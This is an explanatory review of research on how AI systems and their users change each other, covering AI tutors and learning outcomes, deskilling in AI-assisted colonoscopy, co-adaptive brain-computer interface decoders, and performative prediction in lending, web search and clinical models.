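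GPT Base could have harmed learning by giving wrong explanations or by letting students avoid the work. The researchers sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of 57 practice problems, and it was right 51 percent of the time. Students did much worse during practice on problems where the model often made logical errors. But these errors did not clearly change how much GPT Base lowered their scores on the matching exam problems. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used GPT Base mainly as a "crutch". If so, a newer model that made fewer mistakes would not remove the harm, because students would be even more tempted to copy its answers.

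Students took the exam straight after practice, so the trial doesn't show how much they remembered weeks later. GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in two ways, having the solutions and withholding them, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two changes. It does show that practice scores can be a poor guide to learning, since the group with by far the best practice scores did no better on the exam than the group with the worst.

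### AI tutors in 2025 and 2026

Randomized evidence was scarce but is growing quickly. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 causal studies in November 2026, up from 20 in its March edition. Stanford SCALE concluded in March that AI tools often improve students' performance while they have access to them, but that the gains can weaken or disappear in tests without AI.

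A trial in Taipei found a gain in students' skill when they worked without AI. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomized 1,047 students from ten high schools who were taking a Python course. All the students had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which gave guidance rather than answers. One group worked through a fixed sequence of problems, from easy to hard. For the other group, an algorithm inferred each student's understanding from their code and chatbot conversations, then chose a next problem that was as hard as the last one or harder.

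Students took the final exam in person, without digital devices. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn*, the personalized group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Some estimates cited in the article equate this with six to nine months of extra learning. That is hard to take literally for a five-month course, and Hamsa Bastani, one of the researchers, concedes that the conversion is imprecise. Still, the result is strong evidence that adapting tasks to learners as they change can improve their unaided skill. Because both groups had the chatbot, the trial doesn't show whether the chatbot itself helped.

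*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, with more than 6,000 middle-school students, that varied both AI help and the rule for when students could move on. A mastery rule got more students to answer three questions in a row correctly, which was the program's own measure of progress, but it did not by itself improve their scores a week later.

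Students with AI help attempted fewer questions and needed fewer attempts to recover from mistakes. Combining AI with the mastery rule produced the most promising results on the delayed test, but these gains were only marginally significant and were mostly on material from one of the practiced exercises.

*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an earlier experiment with 274 participants, also reports a result favorable to AI. Participants who saw math help written by ChatGPT gained 17 percent, compared with 1.85 percent for those who got no help. The gain from ChatGPT's help was not significantly larger than the gain from help written by human tutors. The AI wrote the help in advance, so participants couldn't ask it to do their work.

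The least favorable result comes from a University of Maryland trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors, which Liu, Sweet and colleagues report in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in the university's online learning system by 0.90. Across all courses, the fall in grades was 0.29 and only marginally significant. Some of the lost participation may have moved to the tutor, but if the tutor had been an equally good substitute, grades should not have fallen.

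These trials used different baselines, so their results are compatible. The Taipei students all had a chatbot, the Turkish control group had only books and notes, and the Maryland control group could presumably open a chatbot of their own. An AI system can choose better problems for a student and still do harm if she uses it instead of solving them herself.

### Learning to code with an assistant

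Adults who learn at work face a similar choice between finishing a task and learning from it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In the experiment, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library that none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

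The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. It was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The score gap was widest on debugging questions. The group without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them to debug. Because the library was new to everyone, the experiment shows the AI group learning less of a new skill, not losing one they already had.

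The researchers watched screen recordings and found six ways in which people used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
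| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The table is a weak basis for advice because people chose their own way of working and the groups are tiny. Those who asked conceptual questions may have been more curious or more skilled to begin with. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has a similar limit. Its participants solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI available on request, and then without it again. People who requested AI did worse in the last phase, but those who were struggling may have been more likely to request it.

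Shen and Tamkin's comparison between the two randomized groups doesn't have this problem. Its main limits are its small size, the short time between task and quiz, and the instruction to work as fast as possible, which gave people little reason to stop and learn. Keeping the comparison group from using AI was also difficult, and in an early pilot 35 percent of that group used it anyway.

### Experienced doctors after AI arrived

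If regular help can slow the learning of a new skill, it might also weaken an existing one. The most direct evidence from medicine concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

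In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 and then had it active on some days and switched off on others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

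This was an observational study, and other things changed besides the use of AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that tiredness or lack of time could have lowered the detection rate. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks their habits may have changed instead.

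The patients also changed. More were men, who have more adenomas, but they were slightly younger, and younger patients have fewer. The fall persisted after the researchers adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably remain. She also notes that the study has no data on how long doctors spent looking for growths, which strongly affects how many they find. Those times would have helped show whether the doctors were rushed.

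A later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimeters. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after its removal. Among less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent, but the difference between the first and last periods almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor performed each examination.

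Both studies could be right. When the researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade after doctors stop using the tool. This would fit Osmani's idea of a changed habit better than it would fit a lost skill. The results for the less experienced Norwegian doctors are harder to interpret, because more than a year of practice separated the first and last periods. They should have improved in that time, so an unchanged rate could hide some loss.

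### When the comparison group has changed too

In the Polish centers, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations. AI seems to have added 2.9 points to their unaided detection rate in the same months, but the rate with AI was still 3.1 points below their unaided rate before the tool arrived. Neither difference is statistically significant on its own, but together they show how much the estimated effect of AI can depend on the baseline.

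A trial that randomizes the days on which doctors use AI shows how doctors who already use it perform when it is switched off for a day. A hospital deciding whether to buy the tool needs to know how its doctors would perform if they had never used it. If using AI has made the doctors in the trial worse without it, their performance on the days without AI is too low a baseline, and the tool will still look more useful than it is.

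Which Polish comparison is more informative depends on why the unaided rate fell. If the cause was a heavier workload, it would have affected examinations with AI too, so the 2.9-point gain within the same months would be the better estimate of AI's effect. If the doctors had come to rely on AI, the 3.1-point loss would be closer to the effect of introducing it. The study doesn't show which explanation is correct.

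Budzyń and colleagues suggest that part of the benefit of AI in earlier randomized trials may reflect eroded skill among the doctors in the comparison groups. Zhou cites a review of 44 such trials in which the detection rate was 44.7 percent with AI and 36.7 percent without. If erosion had lowered the unaided rate by 6 points in every trial, only 2 points of the 8-point difference would be a real improvement. But Zhou objects that one would first have to check whether the doctors who worked without AI in each trial had been using it at other times, because otherwise there would be no erosion to correct for.

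Researchers could avoid the problem by randomizing whole clinics, so that doctors in the comparison group never use the tool. The same method would work in schools. Suppose pupils who never had a chatbot would score 60 on an assignment, and pupils who have used one every day for a year score 65 with it and 50 without. If researchers switched it off for a day, it would appear to add 15 points. If they instead compared these pupils with classes that never had it, they would find that the pupils score 5 points higher with the chatbot and 10 points lower without it.

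## Brain–computer interfaces in which both sides learn

A brain–computer interface lets a person move a cursor, a robotic limb or a character in a game using recorded brain activity. Many of its intended users are paralyzed. Like a tutor, it works well only if its user learns. But she will normally have the device whenever she needs the skill, so researchers care how well she and the device perform together.

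The *decoder* is the rule that turns recorded signals into movement. In a simple decoder, each signal has a weight, and the weighted sum sets a cursor's velocity. Engineers or an algorithm can refit the weights to the user's signals, while the user changes her signals to suit the weights. Engineers call this the two-learner problem.

### One update, step by step

Madduri (2024), in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, studied the problem with muscle signals, which are easier to record than brain signals. Fourteen people without motor disorders wore 64 electrodes on one forearm and tried to keep a cursor on a moving target. Some used the wrist like a joystick, and others opened and closed a fist. Each trial lasted five minutes and began with random weights, so people had little control at first. About every 18 seconds, the decoder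 changed as follows:

1. The computer takes the latest muscle signals and the positions of the cursor and target.
2. It assumes that the person was trying to move toward the target, and calculates the weights that would have turned her signals into that movement most accurately.
3. It mixes these weights with the old ones: new decoder = α × old decoder + (1 − α) × best-fitting decoder.
4. The person sees the cursor respond differently and adjusts her muscles, which produces the signals for the next update.

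The calculated weights suit the signals the user produced with the old decoder. If she has already begun to correct the same error herself, the new decoder adds its correction to hers.

Suppose the user's signal has strength s, the decoder multiplies it by d, and the cursor moves at the right speed when s × d = 1. At first, s = 0.5 and d = 1, so the cursor is too slow. At each update, the user switches to the strength that would have been right for the decoder's previous multiplier, and the decoder moves toward the multiplier that would have been right for her previous strength. The table shows the cursor's speed.

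| Update | Decoder replaced completely (α = 0) | Fast decoder (α = 0.25) | Slow decoder (α = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.36 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With complete replacement, the user and the decoder both double their output, which makes the cursor too fast, so both halve it again, and the cycle repeats forever. The slow decoder leaves most of the correcting to the user and settles quickly.

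Madduri tested the same fast and slow settings on participants. With the slow decoder, they followed the target more accurately and improved more within each trial. They also changed how they used their muscles more, perhaps because the fast decoder changed too quickly for them to learn it.

The best learning rate is still uncertain. *A mathematical model for the two learners problem* (2017) found that moderate rates worked best in theory and in a cursor experiment, largely regardless of the user. Madduri thinks the best rate may vary between people, and points out that some successful decoders for brain implants adapt rapidly. The users of those decoders have often had more practice than her participants.

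### Monkeys with a steady decoder

Keeping the decoder fixed is the simplest way to see what the user learns. Ganguly and Carmena (2009), in *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, fitted a decoder to monkeys' brain activity during arm movements and then left it unchanged. According to Lebedev's (2017) commentary, the decoder used only 10 to 15 neurons and stayed the same for several weeks. The neurons' activity changed and then settled into a stable pattern that gave accurate control.

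The monkeys also learned to use decoders whose weights the researchers had randomly shuffled. This is especially good evidence that the user learns, since a shuffled decoder starts out badly suited to the monkey's brain. Natural drift is also an unlikely explanation, because we wouldn't expect a monkey to become skilled at an arbitrary decoder without practicing on it.

A permanently fixed decoder is hard to use outside the laboratory because electrodes gradually lose some neurons and pick up others. In *Closed-Loop Decoder Adaptation Shapes Neural Plasticity for Skillful Neuroprosthetic Control*, Orsborn, Moorman and colleagues (2014) therefore tested whether monkeys could still build a lasting skill if the decoder adapted occasionally. They let the decoder adapt until a monkey could move the cursor across the whole screen, then held it fixed, letting it adapt again only when performance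 dropped or the recorded neurons changed.

After the initial adaptation stopped, the monkeys kept improving in accuracy, successful trials per minute and cursor path until they reached a plateau. In a comparison series, the researchers retrained the decoder every day. The monkeys could still do the task well, but they did not refine their cursor movements. The daily decoders also started from different weights and used different neurons, so the comparison can't show whether frequent refitting or these abrupt changes prevented the refinement. A later review, *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, similarly concludes that full daily retraining disrupts learning, while occasional adaptation allows skills much like those that develop with a fixed decoder.

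The decoder also influenced which neurons changed. A motor neuron typically fires most for movement in one direction, its preferred direction. Orsborn and colleagues found that neurons were more likely to change their preferred direction if the initial decoder had assigned them the wrong one, so the monkeys' brains were partly correcting the decoder's mistakes.

An adapting decoder may also have effects that a cursor-control score would not reveal. Rajeswaran (2026), in *Sensorimotor Perturbations to Study Neural Computations of Motor Learning*, reports that when decoders adapted to help monkeys, information about the task became concentrated in fewer neurons. *Assistive sensory-motor perturbations influence learned neural representations*, which describes the same line of experiments, reports that this did not happen with fixed decoders. The concentration could matter later if the electrodes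 stopped picking up one of those few neurons.

### Two racers at the Cybathlon

Some of the clearest evidence that human users learn comes from the 2016 Cybathlon, which included a race where people with severe paralysis controlled characters in a computer game with brain signals. Perdikis, Tonin and colleagues (2018), in *The Cybathlon BCI race*, trained two men with spinal cord injuries, P1 and P2, mostly at home. Sixteen scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity as they imagined moving both hands or tried to move both feet. On each stretch of track, the right command sped the character up and a wrong one slowed it down. A character would finish the race in 54 seconds with perfect control and in 162 seconds with no commands.

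| | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training sessions | 35 | 16 |
| Races | 182 | 57 |
| Average time, first four racing sessions | 139 s | 146 s |
| Average time, last four racing sessions | 117 s | 118 s |
| Correct commands, early | 53.8% | 81.9% |
| Correct commands, late | 93.8% | 96.8% |

Faster races could have come from improvements in the decoder alone, so Perdikis and colleagues measured how different the brain signals for hands and feet were, relative to their ordinary variation. This difference, which doesn't depend on how the decoder classifies the signals, grew over training in both men. They recalibrated the decoder only twice for each man, and the signals continued to grow more distinct after the second recalibration, so refitting the decoder can't explain that later growth.

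The race times are harder to interpret because the team also changed the controls. At his own suggestion, P1 began to trigger a third command by giving the other two in quick succession instead of waiting. His average time fell from 130 seconds in the last ten races with the old rule to 112 in the first ten with the new one. He was alternating between the rules in that period, so learning is unlikely to explain much of the difference. Better controls could therefore account for a large part of the drop in his race times. They don't explain the rise in signal quality as easily, although Perdikis and colleagues suspect that the new controls helped him learn.

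P2 won the race. P1 set the competition record of 90 seconds in the qualifying round but took 190 seconds in the final and came fourth. The recordings showed that his usual signal for imagined hand movement had disappeared. Without the recordings, it would have been hard to tell whether his signal or the equipment had failed.

Perdikis and colleagues treat the other teams as a rough control group, because those teams concentrated on the decoder and recalibrated it more often. The comparison is weak evidence that rare recalibration made these two men win, since only six of the ten rival teams answered the questionnaire and their racers differed in many other ways. The evidence that the two men learned is much stronger.

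### Steering the user through the decoder

Because users adapt to the decoder, designers can influence users by changing how the decoder learns. Madduri models the user and the decoder as players in a game. Each adapts to reduce the tracking error plus a penalty for its own effort. The user's effort depends on how strongly her muscles respond, and the decoder's effort is the sum of its squared weights.

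In the earlier example, a signal of 0.5 with a multiplier of 2 gives the same tracking accuracy as a signal of 1 with a multiplier of 1, but the second pair requires twice the signal from the user. A larger penalty on the decoder's weights favors the second pair.

Madduri compared two penalties, one ten times as large as the other. With the larger penalty, the decoder's weights were smaller and people put in more effort, but not enough to make up the whole difference, so the cursor moved more slowly. Tracking accuracy did not differ detectably. With the smaller penalty, the decoder was more responsive. Some people relaxed, some kept up their effort and moved the cursor faster, and others relaxed a little and moved it a little faster. Adjusting the penalty could be useful in rehabilitation, where a therapist may want a patient to use a weak muscle more. A designer could also make people work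 harder without anyone being able to tell from their accuracy.

Madduri and her colleagues published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. Meta Reality Labs Research and the National Science Foundation funded it, according to Gillam's *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (2026). Later work from the same university, *Feature Selection and Decoder Design for Closed-loop Neural Interface Learning* (2026), found that the decoder's settings also governed how quickly people learned to combine continuous tracking with separate commands. According to Madduri, *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (2023) describes a machine that can steer a human–machine pair toward different outcomes without estimating what the person is trying to minimize.

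In *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Waggoner (2026) objects that the experiment shows how the user and decoder behave together but does not uniquely identify how the user adapts. Madduri's team estimated each user's rule for using their muscles by fitting a linear relation between what was on the screen and their muscle signals. The decoder affects what is on the screen, so it can change the estimate even if the user's rule stays the same.

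Suppose a person's muscle signal equals the cursor's distance from the target in centimeters, up to a maximum of 2. With a good decoder, the distance stays below 2 and the fitted slope is 1. With a bad decoder, the distance is always 4, her signal stays at 2, and the fitted slope is 0.5. She has followed the same rule throughout, but she seems to have halved her response. Waggoner also proves that the opposite mistake is possible, because a user's changes can cancel out within a measurement period and leave the estimate unchanged.

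The objection limits what can be concluded from the estimated rules, but Madduri's data contain another sign of learning. People tracked better in the second half of the session than in the first, under the same set of decoder conditions. The decoder restarted at the beginning of every trial, so it couldn't have carried the improvement over. Part of the gain may come from general practice at following a target. Waggoner suggests running longer experiments with fewer restarts, and adding small random changes to the decoder to help separate the user's response from the effects of the loop.

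### Freezing, replaying and bringing back a decoder

These interfaces allow comparisons that are rarely possible with a recommender or a tutor, because researchers can store both the raw signals and every version of the decoder. Suppose that between May and June a user's signal rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the decoder's multiplier from 1 to 1.25. The researchers can run each month's signals through each month's decoder:

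| | May decoder | June decoder |
|---|---|---|
| May signals | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| June signals | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The cursor's speed rose by 0.50. The new signals alone would have added 0.30 and the new decoder alone about 0.13. The remaining 0.07 or so appears only when both change, so it can't be attributed to either one alone.

Replaying signals like this isolates changes in the decoder, but it leaves out the user's reaction. The May signals include her attempts to correct the May decoder's errors, and she would have made different corrections if the June decoder had been moving the cursor. Perdikis and colleagues used replay to decide whether to replace the current decoder. After each session they fitted possible new decoders, simulated their performance on recorded data, and discarded most of them because they did about as well as the current one. This shows that there was little to gain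 from refitting to those signals, but it doesn't show how the men would have learned with a different decoder.

Freezing the decoder while the user keeps using it shows whether she continues to improve, but not how she would have learned if the decoder had kept adapting. Her signals may also change because an electrode has moved, which is why Ganguly and Carmena relied on neurons that they could record steadily for days.

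If a user does well as soon as an old decoder is brought back, she has probably kept her earlier skill. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Sedwick, 2009) describes the skill in Ganguly and Carmena's monkeys as readily recalled and resistant to interference. The first few moments of the test matter most, because the user soon adapts again. In the example, the June signals give a speed of 0.80 with the May decoder, but if she strengthens her signal to 1, the speed returns to 1.00. A researcher who measured only after she had adapted would conclude that changing the decoder had made no difference.

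Some newer methods measure the user's skill during ordinary use. *Towards subject-centered co-adaptive brain-computer interfaces based on backward optimal transport* (Peterson, Spagnolo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that adapts to the signals of a new session while assessing how well the user controls them, so that she can get feedback on her technique.

### When mutual change is welcome

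Few people would object to a decoder that changes its user's brain signals in this way. The user wants to move the cursor, has no particular attachment to her old signals, and can see whether the cursor goes where she intends. In the laboratory, neither she nor the decoder can change the target's position, so it gives both a fixed standard. A recommender, however, can change the taste by which its user judges it.

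Users can usually relearn too, as the monkeys did with shuffled decoders. Learning one use of the interface need not interfere with another. When monkeys had to press a force sensor with one arm while controlling the cursor, their control suffered at first but improved with practice, and their ordinary cursor control was not disrupted. But relearning takes time, and a paralyzed person who depends on the device may have no other way to act in the meantime. An unexpected update could leave her worse off for days, even if it makes the decoder more accurate on recorded signals.

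The standard is also less reliable outside the laboratory, where no on-screen target shows what users want. Madduri describes work that infers their goals from their eye movements while they draw or scroll. If such a system infers the wrong goal, it will refit itself to that goal, and users may settle for the movements it makes easy. They could still notice that the cursor had gone to the wrong place, but they would find it much harder to notice that they had stopped attempting certain movements.

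## Prediction models that change the outcomes they predict

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about people can change the outcome it predicts. If a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it may charge her more interest, which makes default more likely. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true. They showed that if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will match the outcome it causes (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*).

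A forecast that comes true because it influenced the outcome can still leave people worse off. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought this problem into machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. Their examples include credit scores and traffic forecasts, as well as recommendations, which shape people's preferences and therefore what they consume.

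### Stable models and optimal models

Ordinary training assumes that data come from a fixed distribution D, whatever the model predicts. Perdomo and colleagues replace D with D(θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. D(θ) is the distribution of people's characteristics and outcomes that results from using the model. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model predicts a data point z. A model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data it produces:

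PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ)

Because θ appears twice, a model can have a low performative risk either by predicting well or by making people easier to predict. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower loss on the data that this model produces:

average of ℓ(z; θ*) ≤ average of ℓ(z; θ) for every θ, with z drawn from D(θ*)

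A company can use the data it collects while running its model to check whether the model is stable. Those data usually don't show what would happen under a different model, so it is much harder to check whether the model is optimal. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never contradict it.

Companies often respond to changing data by retraining. Each new model minimizes the loss on the data that the previous model produced, so retraining leaves a stable model unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

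ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit. The number γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly its slope changes when the data or parameters change. Together, the conditions ensure that each round of retraining changes the model less than the round before did.

Retraining a model that changes the outcomes it predicts may never lead to a stable prediction. In one example, a bad outcome always happens if the predicted risk is below one half and never happens if it is above one half. After a prediction of 0, everyone has the bad outcome, so retraining raises the prediction to 1. Nobody then has the bad outcome, so the next retraining returns the prediction to 0.

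### A calibrated model that doubles the default rate

Suppose a bank assigns every borrower in a group the same predicted risk θ and charges more interest when θ is higher, so that the probability of default is 0.3 + 0.5θ. When θ = 0, 30 percent of borrowers default, so the bank's first model predicts 0.30. The bank then raises interest, and 45 percent default. Retraining raises the prediction to 0.45, then to 0.525, and each further round halves the remaining distance to 0.60. The predictions converge because ε, which is 0.5, is less than γ/β, which is 1 for squared error.

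| Predicted risk | Borrowers who default | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no warning) | 30% | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 45% | 0.27 |
| 0.60 (stable) | 60% | 0.24 |
| 1 (optimal) | 80% | 0.20 |

At 0.60 the model is perfectly *calibrated*, meaning that its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. But the default rate is twice what it would be with no warning, so half of the defaults are induced drift.

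Squared error is an even worse guide to the borrowers' welfare. Raising the prediction θ makes the borrowers worse off, but it also lowers the squared error, which equals 0.30 − 0.1θ in this example. The performatively optimal model predicts that everyone will default. It has the lowest error because a group in which 80 percent default is easier to predict than one in which 60 percent do. So neither calibration nor low error shows that a model has helped anyone.

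Retraining would not find this optimal model, because on the data from the stable model, a prediction of 1 has an error of 0.40, compared with 0.24 for the stable prediction. The error falls to 0.20 only after the bank has used the new prediction and driven more borrowers into default. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing loss on existing data *learning* and reducing it by changing the data *steering*.

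Perdomo and colleagues also proved a limit on the distance between stable and optimal models. In the bank example, the limit is 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.4, which are both large when predictions can only range from 0 to 1. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, therefore developed algorithms that minimize performative risk directly. With squared error as the loss, such an algorithm would lead the bank to the prediction that harms borrowers most. To avoid this, the loss would also have to count the defaults themselves.

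### How far a platform can steer people

The bank can steer borrowers only if its predictions affect them. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of such influence. One first chooses a population, an outcome and a set of changes that a company could make to its algorithm. The company's *performative power* is the largest average change in the outcome that any of these changes would cause:

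P = maximum over actions f of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

Here z(u) is person u's outcome under the current algorithm, and z_f(u) is the outcome if the company took action f instead. A company with no performative power can only learn from people as they are, while one with more power may also gain by changing them. In a simple economic model, Hardt and colleagues found that performative power is highest for a monopoly, increases with personalization, and decreases with competition.

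Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this power in web search. For five months, 85 volunteers used a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results. The researchers recorded almost 57,000 clicks, nearly all on Google. When they moved the first result down one place, its share of clicks fell from 43 to 24 percent. On searches where Google normally showed a shopping box, the first result received 66 percent fewer clicks in second place below ads and boxes than at the top without them.

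Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. A search engine that ranked results by clicks could therefore produce data that confirmed its own ranking, much as the bank did. Relevance still mattered, because Google's original first result got more clicks at the top than other results did there.

The experiment was a response to a European antitrust case about Google's treatment of rival shopping services. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner combine the 66 percent figure with assumptions about where a rival's visitors come from, and estimate that Google could influence about 30 percent of the rival's traffic. Several of the numbers are assumed, so the estimate is an illustration of the method. The researchers had also contacted the volunteers personally, so the volunteers may not represent other users.

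A more recent field experiment measures something similar to performative power, though it does not use the term. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports that a campaign on a video platform changed at most one in 400 recommendations. During the campaign week, total use rose by about 2 percent and use at night by nearly 15 percent. Both experiments measured behavior, so they show that platforms can steer what people do but not that people's underlying preferences changed.

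### Clinical models that harm patients and still score well

Doctors use prediction models to help decide whom to treat. Researchers often judge these models by their *discrimination*, or how well they separate patients who will have an outcome from those who won't. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher prediction to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't. A model that does no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

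*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) proves that using a model can harm patients while its AUC stays the same or rises. The setup has two groups of patients who differ in a characteristic that doctors ignored before the model, when they treated either everyone or no one. With the model, they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a cutoff, so treatment changes for one group but not for the other. Under these conditions, a substantial set of models will harm the group whose treatment changes and still discriminate well. This can happen even if a model was highly accurate on past patients.

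The main example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to give it only to patients with the longest expected survival. A model predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumor is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumors have lower predicted survival, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is withholding radiotherapy from the patients it would have helped.

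Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumors and half have fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 70 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second survive for six months. Radiotherapy makes no difference to the first group, but without it only 30 percent of the second group survive. Once the hospital follows the model and withholds radiotherapy from the second group, overall survival falls from 60 to 50 percent. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70, because the groups' outcomes are now further apart. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that the AUC could rise by more than 0.1 even when the treatment effect was not extreme.

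Checking calibration would reveal a change, since the model predicted 50 percent survival for the second group and only 30 percent survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model in their setup can stay calibrated after doctors start using it only if it changes no treatment that affects outcomes. Useful and harmful models must therefore both lose calibration.

Retraining would hide the harm. The new model would correctly predict 30 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumors, and the hospital would keep denying them radiotherapy. The model would be calibrated, have a higher AUC than the original, and be performatively stable.

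*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loop for ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In its hypothetical case, a hospital denies ECMO to patients whose predicted survival is below 10 percent. A model predicts 9 percent survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. They don't get ECMO and they die, so the retrained model predicts 0 percent. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital's data will not show it.

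Even when a prediction doesn't change the outcome, it can prevent doctors from learning whether treatment would have saved the patient. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change an outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the prediction did not reduce her chance of survival. But her death looks the same in the records as the death of a patient whom treatment would have saved.

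### Warnings that look wrong because they worked

People sometimes make predictions that they hope will prove false. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) gives the example of an employment office that offers training to people at high risk of long-term unemployment. If the training works, these people find jobs sooner than predicted. *Performative paternalism* describes how pandemic forecasts can prompt precautions that make the forecasts look inaccurate.

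The effect can also run in the opposite direction from the bank example. Suppose the probability of a dangerous infection is 0.6 − 0.5θ, where θ is the predicted risk, because doctors treat more when the predicted risk is higher. Without warnings, 60 percent of patients get the infection, and a model that predicts 0.60 is calibrated, with a squared error of 0.24. Once doctors act on this prediction, only 30 percent get the infection. The model now seems to overstate the risk by a factor of two, and its squared error rises to 0.30.

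If the hospital retrains the model on these patients, the prediction drops to 0.30. Doctors treat fewer people, and infections rise to 45 percent. With further retraining, the prediction swings up and down until it settles at 0.40, where it is calibrated but more patients are infected than under the original warning. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists underestimated risk and oscillation among the dangers of retraining on outcomes that a model has influenced. Always predicting 1 would cut infections to 10 percent in this example, with an error of 0.90. Real doctors, though, would probably start to ignore a warning that never varied, as Google's users did with poor advertisements.

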